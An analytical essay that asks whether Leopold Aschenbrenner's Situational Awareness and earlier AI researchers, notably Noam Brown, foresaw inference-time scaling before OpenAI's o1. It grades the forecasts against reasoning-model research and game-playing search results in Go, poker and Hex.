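# Did Short-Timeline Arguments Predict Inference-Time Scaling Before o1?

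## What inference-time scaling is, and what predicting it would mean

Inference-time scaling means improving a language model's results by using more computation while it answers a question. Researchers call this computation test-time compute or inference compute, to distinguish it from the training compute used beforehand to build the model. Until 2024, developers improved their models mainly by spending more on training, and answers stayed cheap. In his 2026 lecture slides *RL for LLMs*, Noam Brown puts the cost of a ChatGPT query without reasoning at under one cent.

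On 12 September 2024, Brown's employer, OpenAI, released o1-preview, a model trained to write out a long stretch of reasoning before each answer. OpenAI also published evidence that the o1 series' results improve steadily as the reasoning gets longer. Such models are now called reasoning models.

By then several writers had already argued that AI able to do most human cognitive work would arrive within about five years, a forecast known as a short timeline. Some of them had also published transition plans, which propose what governments, companies or researchers should do as such AI approaches. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) is the best-known text to offer both. Having foreseen inference-time scaling would be some reason to take these writers' other forecasts seriously, and a much better one than having fitted it into their arguments after o1 came out.

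### How a language model learns to reason at length

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first stage and until 2024 by far the largest, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* (2025) describes how a model's prediction error falls along a smooth power law as its size, data and training compute grow. These scaling laws made pretraining attractive to developers, who used them to decide what to buy next, and forecasters could extrapolate them.

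A pretrained model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every token it produces, so a one-word answer to a hard question takes about as much computation as a one-word answer to an easy one. A chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer, increases the computation because it makes the text longer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. Asked directly how many apples the cafeteria has, the model answered 27. When the prompt included a different problem with its steps written out, the model worked through 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

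On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, this change to the prompt more than doubled the scores of the largest models in the experiment. It did little or nothing for single-step problems, and it did not help models much smaller than about 100 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues also tested whether the extra computation alone explained the gain. The score stayed close to the level without reasoning when the model printed a row of dots in place of the reasoning, and also when it wrote its reasoning after the answer. So a model needs useful intermediate results to build on, not just more computation, and a good part of the difficulty in scaling inference lay in getting models to produce them.

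Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, turned out to be a way of doing that. OpenAI gave few details of how it trained o1, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method four months later in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The trainers gave a pretrained model questions with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, and sampled 16 attempts at each. A program marked the final answers and checked the format. The algorithm then subtracted the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, divided the result by the group's standard deviation, and adjusted the model to make better-than-average attempts more likely. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all 16 fail, the model learns nothing from the question.

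The reward did not depend on how the model reasoned or for how long. Responses still grew longer throughout training, and the model began to re-examine its own steps. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a 15-question contest for the strongest American high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Late in the run the trainers doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and length and accuracy both jumped. The method is limited to questions whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek found that this model, which it called R1-Zero, was weak at writing and at questions on general subjects, so it trained a separate successor, DeepSeek-R1, in several stages that also used material other than reasoning problems.

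### What OpenAI published in September 2024

OpenAI's announcement of o1, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), included two plots of the model's accuracy on the AIME. One plotted accuracy against the computation used for reinforcement learning, and the other against the computation o1 used to answer. Accuracy rose smoothly in both.

The horizontal axes were logarithmic. ARC Prize, an organisation that runs a benchmark of visual puzzles, explained that this means accuracy rises linearly while compute rises exponentially. In symbols, accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(compute), so every order of magnitude (a factor of ten, or OOM) adds b percentage points. If ten times the compute lifts a model from 50% to 60%, reaching 70% takes a hundred times the original compute. The line must eventually flatten, since no model can score above 100%. OpenAI put no units on the compute axes, so nobody outside the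 company could read off b or tell how many orders of magnitude the plots covered.

The scores themselves were clearer. OpenAI's appendix gives these figures for the 2024 AIME, with GPT-4o as the earlier model for comparison:

| Model | One answer per problem | Vote among 64 answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |

With 1,000 answers per problem and a learned scoring function to choose among them, o1 reached 93%. In September the public got o1-preview, an earlier version, so the gap between the two rows matters when someone quotes the headline number. The gains were also uneven across subjects. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, o1 scored 90.8% against 88.0% for GPT-4o, and human raters preferred o1-preview for mathematics and coding but not for some ordinary writing tasks.

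In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, a podcast interview recorded after o1's release, Brown explained why extra reasoning helps with some tasks more than others. It helps most when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. Someone solving a Sudoku puzzle can try possibilities and recognise the solution, but someone who does not know the capital of Bhutan will not get it right even after thinking for two years.

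It also takes more time. ARC Prize needed 70 hours to run the new model on 400 of its puzzles, or about ten minutes per puzzle. GPT-4o took 30 minutes, or under five seconds per puzzle.

By 2026, the leading developers' main models all reasoned at length before answering hard questions. Brown's slides show running times growing from seconds for o1 to minutes for its successor o3, hours for the OpenAI system that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and days or weeks for models working inside software that keeps them on a task.

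### Three ways to spend more on an answer

The most direct way to scale inference is to let one chain of thought run longer. Each step can draw on everything written before it, so the model can check a result, find a mistake and try another approach. OpenAI reports that o1 learned to do all three. The drawback is delay, because the model generates tokens one after another.

Another way is to sample many answers and choose among them. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, drew 40 chains of thought per question from PaLM-540B, a large Google model, and took the most common final answer. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4% with no further training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why voting can work even when the model is usually wrong. If the model finds the right answer 30% of the time and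 its mistakes are scattered over many different answers, the right answer is still the most frequent one and wins the vote with enough samples.

The same reasoning shows why voting stops helping. A vote converges on the model's most common answer, so if that answer is wrong, more samples make the vote more likely to return it. The *Guide* puts the point of diminishing returns at about 40 samples, and the curve in Brown's slides is flat before 100. A checker can improve accuracy further because it can pick out a correct answer that came up only once. The checker may be a program that tests the answer or a second model that scores it, as in o1's 93%. Sampling can also save time because the answers can be generated in parallel. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that one long chain used fewer tokens to reach a given accuracy,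 while parallel votes could reach it 1.6 times faster.

The remaining way is explicit search, in which a program outside the model lays out possible moves, has them judged and follows the promising ones. Programs for Go and chess had long worked like this. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) applied it to GPT-4 on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which four numbers, such as 4, 9, 10 and 13, must be combined by arithmetic to make 24. At each of three steps, GPT-4 proposed possible next equations and rated each one as sure, maybe or impossible, and the program kept the best five. This solved 74% of the puzzles, compared with 4% for a single chain of thought and 9% for a vote over 100 chains. Single chains did badly because about 60% of them had already gone wrong in their first three words, and ordinary chains of that period carried on after a bad start. The comparison slightly overstates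 the benefit of search, since the puzzle has only three steps and its partial solutions are easy to judge, unlike much open-ended work.

The best way to use inference compute depends on the question. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024), published a month before o1, compared several methods on competition mathematics. When a model's first attempt was nearly right, revising it tended to work better than sampling afresh. On harder problems, many separate attempts or a search worked better. Choosing the method by difficulty matched plain sampling with about a quarter of the compute, but that figure excludes the compute used to judge difficulty, which took 2,048 samples per question. On problems that a small model could sometimes solve, extra inference compute could make it outperform a model about 14 times larger. On the hardest problems, extra inference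 compute helped very little, and more pretraining worked better. Snell and colleagues also had to train their models specially to revise and check answers, because ordinary models did neither well.

### Prediction and accommodation

Suppose one person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results correctly, and adds that the hundredth will be heads. Another writes down all 100 results before the first toss, gets the first 99 right, and also has heads for the last. Both have given the same list, and the same evidence fits it, but nearly everyone would bet on the hundredth toss with the second person.

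The philosopher Patrick Maher devised this case, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) sets out his explanation. The odds against guessing 99 tosses by luck are about 6 × 10²⁹ to one, so the second person very probably has a reliable method, which is a reason to believe the next call. The first person has shown only that they can remember the results. Prediction means stating a claim before the evidence is known, while accommodation means adjusting a theory to fit evidence already in. On this view, a successful prediction matters because of what it suggests about the forecaster's method.

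Dates are a useful but imperfect guide to whether an argument predicted something or accommodated it. Like most recent philosophers, Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, distinguishes the two by whether someone designed the hypothesis to fit the data. Astronomers knew of the oddity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein, but he seems not to have used it in building general relativity, so the theory counts as predicting it. Conversely, o1's code name, Strawberry, leaked before the model came out in September 2024, as Brown recalled in the Sequoia interview, so a writer could have fitted an argument to the rumours before the release.

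In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober (2004) suggest that accommodating known data is a poor method only where nothing guards against overfitting, which means shaping a theory so closely to past data that it fails on new data. A forecaster who revised a timeline after o1 acted sensibly, but the revision is not evidence that the original forecast rested on a good method.

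### The five claims

"Models will get better at reasoning" is too vague to be much of a prediction, because almost any progress would confirm it. A full prediction of inference-time scaling would have included five claims, all made before 12 September 2024, which are best judged separately.

1. *General language models would gain from more computation per answer.* Success in Go does not establish this, because the search methods there were specific to games. Nor does it count as foresight to say in 2024 that written reasoning or a 40-sample vote helps, since both results dated from 2022. The text has to expect gains well beyond the point where voting levels off.

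2. *Reinforcement learning on long reasoning would unlock the gain.* In the Sequoia interview Brown separated saying that there should be a way for a model to think for longer from actually delivering one, and he recalled that much of the research on the way to o1 had failed. A text that names the method therefore deserves more credit than one that hopes for some method.

3. *The gain would have a stated size.* The natural form is an exchange rate: how many orders of magnitude of inference compute give the same improvement as one order of magnitude of training compute. A benchmark score or a length of task would also do, provided that later results could show it to be wrong.

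4. *It would come by a stated date.* Without one, a forecast can wait indefinitely to come true. "Within a year or two" is good enough here, and "eventually" is not.

5. *It would have stated consequences for cost, the number of running copies, security and policy.* If an answer takes a thousand times the compute, the same hardware can run only a thousandth as many copies at once, which matters a great deal to any forecast that relies on millions of automated workers. Brown's slides add that a model's weights, the stored numbers a thief would steal, become relatively less important as inference compute becomes more so. They also point out that safety tests typically spend under $100 on a task for which a hostile state could spend $10 million.

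Some of these claims were harder to make than others. Anyone who knew the Go results could reasonably have made the first, while the third and fifth required a model of how the technology would work and what it would cost. A writer may be right about some claims and not address others, which count as neither hits nor misses. A forecast that some unnamed future improvement would continue progress makes none of the five claims, even though o1 turned out to be such an improvement.

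## The case that Situational Awareness predicted it

Fourteen weeks before OpenAI released o1-preview, Aschenbrenner (2024) wrote in *Situational Awareness* that language models could do far more if they learned to think for longer than a few minutes at a time. He suggested a kind of training that might teach them to do this and estimated how much they would gain from it. In an interview on the day the essay came out, he also guessed how long it would take. He deserves credit, on this view, because he said all this publicly while the best public models still reasoned for a few hundred tokens.

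### The three drivers of progress

Aschenbrenner forecasts by counting orders of magnitude. He argues that models improve reliably with every tenfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. On this view, anyone who can project effective compute can roughly project abilities. He attributes the progress from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4 (2023), both OpenAI models, to three drivers.

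One is physical computing power. He concludes from estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, that OpenAI used 3,000 to 10,000 times as much compute to train GPT-4 as GPT-2, or 3.5 to 4 OOMs. Another is algorithmic efficiency, which he thinks added 1 to 2 OOMs over the same years. Both fit long-run trends of about half an OOM a year.

The remaining driver is what he calls unhobbling, meaning changes that release abilities a trained model already has. One example is chain of thought, which he estimates is worth more than a tenfold increase in effective compute on mathematics and reasoning. Another is training on people's ratings of answers, which made raters like a small model as much as one over 100 times its size without that training. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had found that the same underlying GPT-4 model completed 5% of a set of tasks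 when raw and nearly 40% after better training, tools and supporting software. Aschenbrenner admits that such gains are hard to convert into OOMs, and claims only that they are at least roughly as large as those from the other two drivers.

For the four years to the end of 2027, Aschenbrenner expects 2 to 3 more orders of magnitude from physical compute and 1 to 3 from algorithms, for a total of 3 to 6 and a best guess of about 5. He expects this to produce another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he likens to going from a preschooler to a clever high-school student. Unhobbling would also turn chatbots into agents that carry out whole projects. He therefore thought it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models could do the work of an AI researcher, which is what he means by artificial general intelligence (AGI).

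### What he wrote about thinking for longer

According to Aschenbrenner, three things separate a chatbot from a remote colleague. A model starts each task without the background a new employee picks up in the first month, cannot use a computer the way a person does, and cannot work on anything for long. He sees a large "test-time compute overhang" behind the last limitation.

Aschenbrenner argues that most valuable mental work takes hours, weeks or months, and that a scientist who could think about a hard problem for only five minutes would never make a breakthrough. He then treats each token from GPT-4 as one word of a person's internal monologue. The individual words were good, but GPT-4 could string only hundreds of them together coherently before it went off course or got stuck. Developers had recently enabled models to read very long documents, but this did not help them write at length.

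Aschenbrenner describes two ways a model can improve. More pretraining can make each token better, or the model can learn to use more tokens. He argues that the second change alone would bring an enormous jump, even if each token were no better than GPT-4's, just as a person can do much more in a few months than in a few minutes. This distinction makes the passage a prediction about inference, not just about models improving.

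He also explains why models could not already do it. In pretraining, models learn from published text, and hardly anyone publishes a month of their own thoughts on a project, including the wrong turns. The data therefore contain few examples of planning and self-correction over long stretches, and he concludes in a footnote that the ability will need "a new kind of training". In the main text he suggests that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach a model to correct its errors, make plans and search over possible solutions, since it already has most of the raw ability and lacks only a few skills for putting it together. He compares the change to a driver who runs on autopilot until a confusing junction, then asks the passenger to be quiet so they can think, a shift from what psychologists call System 1 to System 2.

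Later events support much of this. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to check its own steps through reinforcement learning alone, with no further pretraining. *OpenAI o1, Llama 4, and AlphaZero of LLMs*, a commentary on the release, also uses the word "overhang". It argues that a model with public weights has more ability than its users can see, because training it to reason at length improves it significantly.

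The word "small" has proved less accurate. More reinforcement learning kept improving o1, so developers had good reason to use a lot of it. But Aschenbrenner hedged nearly every step of his argument with a "might", a "perhaps" or an "if".

### From minutes to months

To convert token counts into working time, Aschenbrenner assumes that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute and works 40 hours a week, which makes 6,000 tokens an hour and 240,000 a workweek. His table gives only the order of magnitude in each row ("100s", "1,000s" and so on), so the arithmetic is easier to check from a specific number, such as the 300 tokens, or three minutes of thought, that he used in the interview.

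| Tokens | Working time at 100 tokens a minute | Aschenbrenner's label | Extra test-time compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 3 minutes | A few minutes | none (ChatGPT in June 2024) |
| 3,000 | 30 minutes | Half an hour | +1 OOM |
| 30,000 | 5 hours | Half a workday | +2 OOMs |
| 300,000 | 50 hours, or 1¼ workweeks | A workweek | +3 OOMs |
| 3,000,000 | 500 hours, or 12½ workweeks | Multiple months | +4 OOMs |

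The labels are a little loose. A million tokens is only about four weeks of thinking, so "multiple months" would take two million or more. But the last column does not depend on the thinking speed. If people think at 200 tokens a minute, every time in the table halves, but going from 300 tokens to 3 million is still a factor of 10,000.

The more important assumption is that a model's three-millionth token can be as useful as its three-hundredth. Aschenbrenner knew this was false of GPT-4, and the new training was meant to make it true.

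### Four orders of magnitude for three

Aschenbrenner measures progress in training compute, so he had to convert longer thinking into those terms. He used a 2021 study of the board game Hex, in which about 1.2 OOMs more compute during play could replace 1 OOM of training compute. At that rate, 4 OOMs more compute for thinking would equal about 3.3 OOMs of training compute. He rounds this down to 3 OOMs of pretraining compute, which he compares very roughly to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

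That comparison holds only for effective compute. In the raw figures he cites, OpenAI used 1.5 to 2 OOMs more compute for GPT-4 than for GPT-3. Elsewhere he roughly estimates that better algorithms supplied half of the total increase between the two models. Adding that half brings the total to 3 to 4 OOMs, which matches.

Aschenbrenner makes the estimate explicitly conditional on language models behaving like the Hex programs, and offers no evidence that they do. If language models needed 2 OOMs of test-time compute to match 1 OOM of training compute, the same 4 OOMs of test-time compute would match only 2 OOMs of training compute, and the gain would fall well short of a GPT-3-to-GPT-4 jump. Even so, his figure is specific enough for later measurements to contradict, unlike a general prediction that models will reason better.

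### What he used AlphaGo for

Aschenbrenner brings up AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, in a different part of the essay, where he discusses a shortage of training data. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, and Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web, holds only about 30 trillion after fairly simple removal of duplicates. Developers can train on the same text repeatedly, but he cites research in which the benefit fell to almost nothing after about 16 passes. He writes that without something new, the pretraining approach would run out and progress would plateau despite the huge investments.

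Aschenbrenner hopes the way out is for models to learn more as a student does. A good student reads a few pages of a mathematics textbook, thinks about them, tries a practice problem, fails, gets feedback and tries again until they understand the method. A model in pretraining skims the whole book once, very quickly. AlphaGo learned in both ways. It first imitated expert human games, then played millions of games against itself and became better than any human. Aschenbrenner calls finding an equivalent of this self-play for language models a key research problem. He thinks the laboratories will probably solve it, but sees "a very real chance things stall out".

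Aschenbrenner treats the two passages as separate topics in the essay. The AlphaGo passage is about how a model could keep learning when the data run short, and the Hex passage is about how much it could gain from spending more compute on an answer. They are easy to confuse because reasoning models turned out to be an answer to both problems. His description of a student who keeps attempting a problem until the answer comes out right is closer to how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero than anything he wrote about the overhang.

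### What he told Patel

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Aschenbrenner about this point in *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (June 2024). Aschenbrenner called the difficulty of unlocking the overhang a key question for the next few years of AI progress and connected it to his timeline: "In the short timelines AI world, it's not that hard." He reasoned that a model would have to learn only a few new kinds of token, some to mark a mistake and a decision to think again, and others to lay out a plan before starting the work.

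Patel objected that evolution took a very long time to produce deliberate thinking, and that few animals have it. He asked what would play the role here that trillions of tokens of internet text had played in pretraining. Aschenbrenner answered mostly by analogy. Pretraining had left models with a large bundle of unused abilities, and training on human ratings had already turned some of them into a useful chatbot. People also depend on teachers when young but can teach themselves by college, and he thought models were just entering that stage. He said reinforcement learning was "super finicky", but that the best possible data for a learner is a problem the learner has failed at and then worked out.

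This does not fully answer Patel, who wanted to know what signal would show whether a model was thinking well. For that signal, DeepSeek used a program that checked final answers. Aschenbrenner did not say what the signal would be, or that some subjects would be much easier to train on than others.

He was more specific about timing, saying it would not happen within the next month. When Patel joked that "a while" for him meant half a year, he estimated six months to three years. He also said the overhang was closely related to the data shortage, which he had left mostly implicit in the essay.

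### How much the 2027 forecast depended on it

Aschenbrenner's headline count of 3 to 6 OOMs covers only physical compute and algorithmic efficiency. He treats unhobbling, which includes longer thinking, as a separate improvement in usefulness. Adding the 3 OOMs from longer thinking would have raised his best guess from 5 to 8. He left them out, so he did not reach 2027 by counting a breakthrough that had not happened yet.

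But the forecast of AGI by 2027 depends on more than the OOM count. The system Aschenbrenner describes can work independently on a large project for weeks. A model that loses track of its task after a few hundred tokens cannot do that, however good each token is. In the interview, he said that more scaling might make models reliable enough at each step to keep going, or that new training might teach them to stop, check and plan. Either would be enough, so the forecast required models to become capable of long tasks, but not necessarily through inference-time scaling.

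Aschenbrenner lists uncertainties in both directions. Progress could stall at the data limit, or unhobbling might not go far enough, leaving expert chatbots instead of the expert colleagues he expected. But a simple method for unlocking the test-time compute overhang could bring AGI earlier than 2027. The essay therefore treats longer thinking both as part of the expected path and as something that could speed it up, and it is not entirely clear how much of it he had already built into the 2027 date.

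In AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review* (2025), the reviewer, who had read *Situational Awareness* a year after its publication, thought its forecast for base models was looking wrong because OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had been underwhelming. On unhobbling, though, the reviewer thought Aschenbrenner was "looking quite good", and asked whether he would be vindicated if the predicted jump arrived but came entirely from unhobbling.

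Such an outcome would probably confirm Situational Awareness only in part. It would confirm the overhang and what Aschenbrenner expected AI to be able to do, but it would count against the argument he put first, that the jump follows from straight lines in training compute and algorithms. It would also make his date harder to defend, because he had a long trend to extrapolate for compute and nothing comparable for unhobbling.

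### Who credits him, and for what

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published an early endorsement, *OpenAI Unhobbles o1, Epitomizing the Relentless Pace of AI Progress* (2024), the week after o1's release. It cites Aschenbrenner's complaint that chatbots had to answer with whatever came to mind first, and his prediction that giving them time to think would be a critical form of unhobbling. From OpenAI's two compute plots, it concludes that "Aschenbrenner was right". The comparison is accurate, although the group had a reason to want a forecaster of rapid progress to be right, since it was also using the result to press Congress for AI safety legislation.

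Dubach (2026) gives the fullest endorsement in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a scorecard of the essay's forecasts. It counts the overhang among the successes and lists the models that followed: o1, DeepSeek-R1, the extended-thinking versions of Anthropic's Claude, and GPT-5. Dubach concludes that Aschenbrenner "had predicted a model category that did not yet exist". Dubach also considers the objection that people in San Francisco simply knew more about what the laboratories were doing, and replies that test-time compute was not yet the consensus inside the laboratories in June 2024. He gives no evidence for this, and Aschenbrenner had until recently worked at OpenAI, so the reply needs checking against what researchers were saying at the time.

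Dubach's scorecard has two errors. He writes that o1 arrived four months after the essay, but the gap was a little over three months. He also writes that Aschenbrenner inferred the idea from AlphaGo research on trading off training compute against test-time compute. In the essay, that tradeoff comes from the Hex study, and AlphaGo is an example of learning by self-play. The second error probably began with Aschenbrenner himself, who told Patel that the tradeoff came from "a great paper on AlphaGo" and that 4 OOMs of test-time compute were equivalent to almost 3.5 OOMs of model size. Dubach recommends reading the essay alongside that interview.

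The correction slightly weakens the case for foresight, because the numerical part of the prediction rests on one study of a simpler game rather than on AlphaGo, one of the most famous systems in the field. That part also holds only if the study's result carries over to language. The argument that models lacked the skills for long reasoning, and could learn them, does not depend on either game.

Dubach also qualifies the credit, noting that Aschenbrenner did not emphasise this way that test-time compute would support his framework. He adds that pretraining slowed relative to reinforcement learning, which complicates a forecast based on adding up five orders of magnitude.

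The overhang claim already stood out at the time of the interview. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, summarised this part of the conversation as "Test time compute overhang will be key". Aschenbrenner had also called it a key question, which he had not said about every item on his list of ways in which models were hobbled. This helps answer a sceptic who suspects hindsight, since the overhang discussion takes up only about three pages of a 165-page essay, and anyone who searches an essay that long after the fact may find something that resembles the news.

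### Grading the passage on the five claims

Aschenbrenner clearly predicted that general language models would gain from more computation per answer. He was writing about GPT-4 and its successors, not game programs, and he expected gains to continue over 4 orders of magnitude of extra compute, far beyond the roughly 1.6 at which voting levels off. He also expected the model to use the extra tokens in one connected effort, as o1 does. Sequoia Capital's summary of its interview with the o1 researchers describes their inference-time scaling laws as a new dimension for improving AI, separate from the size of the model and its training data. This is close to Aschenbrenner's distinction between better tokens and more of them.

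Aschenbrenner also deserves credit, with some reservations, for naming reinforcement learning as the way to unlock the gain. He listed three of the skills it would teach and explained why pretraining had not taught them. According to *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, OpenAI attributes most of the o-series' improvement to longer chains of thought, so he had the right mechanism as well. But he hedged with "perhaps" and expected a small amount of reinforcement learning to be enough. He also did not say how the training would tell good reasoning from bad, which was the part that both made the method work and limited it.

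Aschenbrenner's prediction about the size of the gain deserves partial credit. His exchange rate, "+4 OOMs for +3", is falsifiable in principle, but he attached it to no particular test and applied it to all kinds of thinking alike, whereas o1's gains varied widely by subject. He did make one forecast about a named benchmark, GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Claude 3 Opus scored about 60% on it in June 2024 by voting among 32 attempts, and he expected the benchmark to fall within a model generation or two. OpenAI's o3 then reached 88%. That forecast was good, but he never said how much of the improvement would come from longer thinking, so it doesn't test the exchange rate.

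The date also deserves partial credit, mostly for the interview. Situational Awareness gives no date for the overhang, only a general expectation of agent-like colleagues by 2027. In the interview he gave a range of six months to three years, which is wide but bounded, and from June 2024 it runs from December 2024 to June 2027. If the event is the first reasoning model, he was too cautious, because it came in September 2024. If the event is a model that can usefully work through millions of tokens on one project, the range fits much better, because running times grew from seconds to hours or more over the next two years.

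The passage is weakest on consequences, although he did more here than it first appears. Later in the essay he estimates how many automated researchers the world's AI chips could run in 2027. He assumes tens of millions of chips, enough to produce about a trillion tokens an hour, and divides by the 6,000 tokens a person thinks in an hour, or 100 a minute. This gives about 200 million researchers, or 100 million if half the chips are set aside for experiments. In a footnote he acknowledges that such models will use more test-time compute, but says the 100-tokens-a-minute figure already accounts for this.

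The estimate of 100 million automated researchers holds only if a model needs no more tokens than a person to do the same work. If it needed ten times as many, the estimate would fall to 10 million. Aschenbrenner saw that longer thinking would use up capacity for running copies, but he assumed a fixed amount of thinking and did not consider what would happen if it were larger.

He also did not work out what the extra thinking would cost, although his own figures allow it. At the price he uses for GPT-4 Turbo, about three cents per thousand tokens, a 240,000-token workweek costs roughly $7 and a 3-million-token project about $90. It is easy to see why he did not treat those costs as an obstacle. Still, it would have been reasonable to include them, since they follow directly from the overhang and anyone could later have checked them against the bill for a reasoning model.

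## The case that AI researchers had said it first

In February 2023, sixteen months before Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, Noam Brown said on two podcasts that language models could improve enormously if someone found a general way to spend more computation on each answer. Brown, who was then at Meta and later helped build o1, based this on game-playing programs, in which he and others had already measured the effect. If people in the field took the idea for granted by 2024, Aschenbrenner was reporting it more than forecasting it, and an accurate report of what colleagues think is weaker evidence for the rest of his timeline than a successful forecast would be.

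### Go programs that stop to think

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching through enormous numbers of possible continuations and scoring the position at the end of each with a formula. In its simplest form, such a formula gives every piece a value and adds the values up. In a 2023 No Priors podcast interview, *The bot Cicero can collaborate, scheme and build trust with humans*, Brown explained why this approach failed in Go. A good player can look at a Go board and tell who is winning but can't say why, so nobody could write the formula.

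Google DeepMind's AlphaGo instead learned to evaluate positions from its training games. On each turn, its neural network picked out some promising moves. The program simulated one of them, followed by a promising reply and further moves, then estimated who was ahead and used the estimate to update its rating of the original move. After repeating this process many times, it played the move it had examined most. Researchers call this method Monte Carlo tree search.

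AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Brown recalled that AlphaGo took about 30 seconds per move and was noticeably worse than top humans when it had to play instantly. He thought people had underrated this at the time.

In a July 2023 Twitter thread, Brown quantified the effect of search on AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo that learned entirely from self-play. AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of about 5,200 with search and about 3,000 without it. In the Elo system, a player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to win about 76% of the time, and a player rated 400 points above, about 91%. Brown equated AlphaGo Zero's gain from search to roughly 100,000 times more pretraining.

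A factor of 100,000 is about 16.6 doublings, so Brown's comparison implies that each doubling of training compute adds about 130 of the 2,200 Elo points. That is enough to beat the previous version a little over two-thirds of the time. The 100,000 is an extrapolation, because it assumes that this rate holds through all 16 or 17 doublings.

### Why poker needed a different search

Brown had seen the same effect in his own research. For several years, university teams entered poker programs in an annual competition, which became a contest to build the biggest program. Texas hold'em has about 2.5 billion possible hands by the last round of betting, too many to work out a strategy for each, so the programs sorted similar hands into groups and played every hand in a group the same way. Brown's team at Carnegie Mellon University went from 5,000 groups to 30,000 and then 90,000, and each year's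 program beat the previous year's.

In 2015 the team's program, Claudico, played 80,000 hands against four professionals. It lost by 9.1 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per 100 hands, according to Brown's slides. Claudico had trained for about two months on a thousand processors, but it acted instantly during a game. The professionals stopped to think in difficult spots, sometimes for five seconds and sometimes for a minute.

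Brown then tested having the program work out a better strategy for the current hand during play. He told No Priors that this improved its play about as much as making the model 100,000 times larger. He had scaled his models about a hundredfold in three years of doctoral work, which now seemed to him "just a footnote". He spent the next year on search. In January 2017, Libratus, the program he built with Tuomas Sandholm, decisively beat four top professionals.

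Libratus couldn't use AlphaGo's method unchanged. A Go program can evaluate a position from the board alone because both players see all of it, but the value of a poker bet depends on what the opponent thinks the bettor may hold. If a player bets large only with strong hands, opponents will fold, so the right way to play a strong hand depends on how the same player would have played weak ones. The search therefore has to track every hand each player might have, which in two-player hold'em means 1,326 two-card combinations.

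That list is manageable, but many games have a much longer one. In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* (2025), another podcast interview, Brown gave the example of Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the identity of 40 pieces. There are close to 40 factorial possible arrangements, too many for the poker methods to handle.

Language is harder still than Go or poker, which have fixed legal moves and rules that settle who won. A model writing a proof or a business plan has a very large number of possible continuations at every step, and no rule for judging whether a half-finished argument is going well. The Tree of Thoughts experiment in 2023 got around this by having GPT-4 rate its own partial solutions, but on a puzzle with only three steps. The hosts of Latent Space also mentioned DeepSeek's finding that Monte Carlo tree search had not helped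 its language models much.

The game results therefore gave researchers a good idea of how large the gains from inference-time scaling might be. They gave much less reason to think that anyone could achieve those gains in language, since even moving from Go to poker had required a new method.

### The price of search in Hex

Brown's comparisons were rough. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the trade-off between training compute and inference compute more carefully, and Aschenbrenner took his exchange rate from this study. Jones used Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a diamond-shaped board with a chain of tokens. The rules are simple, and the game can be made harder just by enlarging the board.

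Jones trained about 200 models with AlphaZero, the general version of AlphaGo Zero's method, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The smallest network had a single neuron and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. He saved 2,800 snapshots at different points in training and rated them by having them play one another. To fix the scale, he matched the best ones against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes, and gave perfect play a rating of zero. Training them all took about 500 hours on graphics cards.

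On the steep part of the curve, ten times the training compute added about 500 Elo, or 150 points per doubling. Jones also describes the result as needing about twice the opponent's compute to win two-thirds of games, which corresponds to about 120 points per doubling. Brown's implied 130 falls between them. Small differences in this number change the estimate greatly because it affects an exponent. At 150 points per doubling, AlphaGo Zero's search would be equivalent to about 26,000 times more training, and at 120 to about 330,000 times. Brown's figure of 100,000 is a fair middle estimate if Go behaves like Hex.

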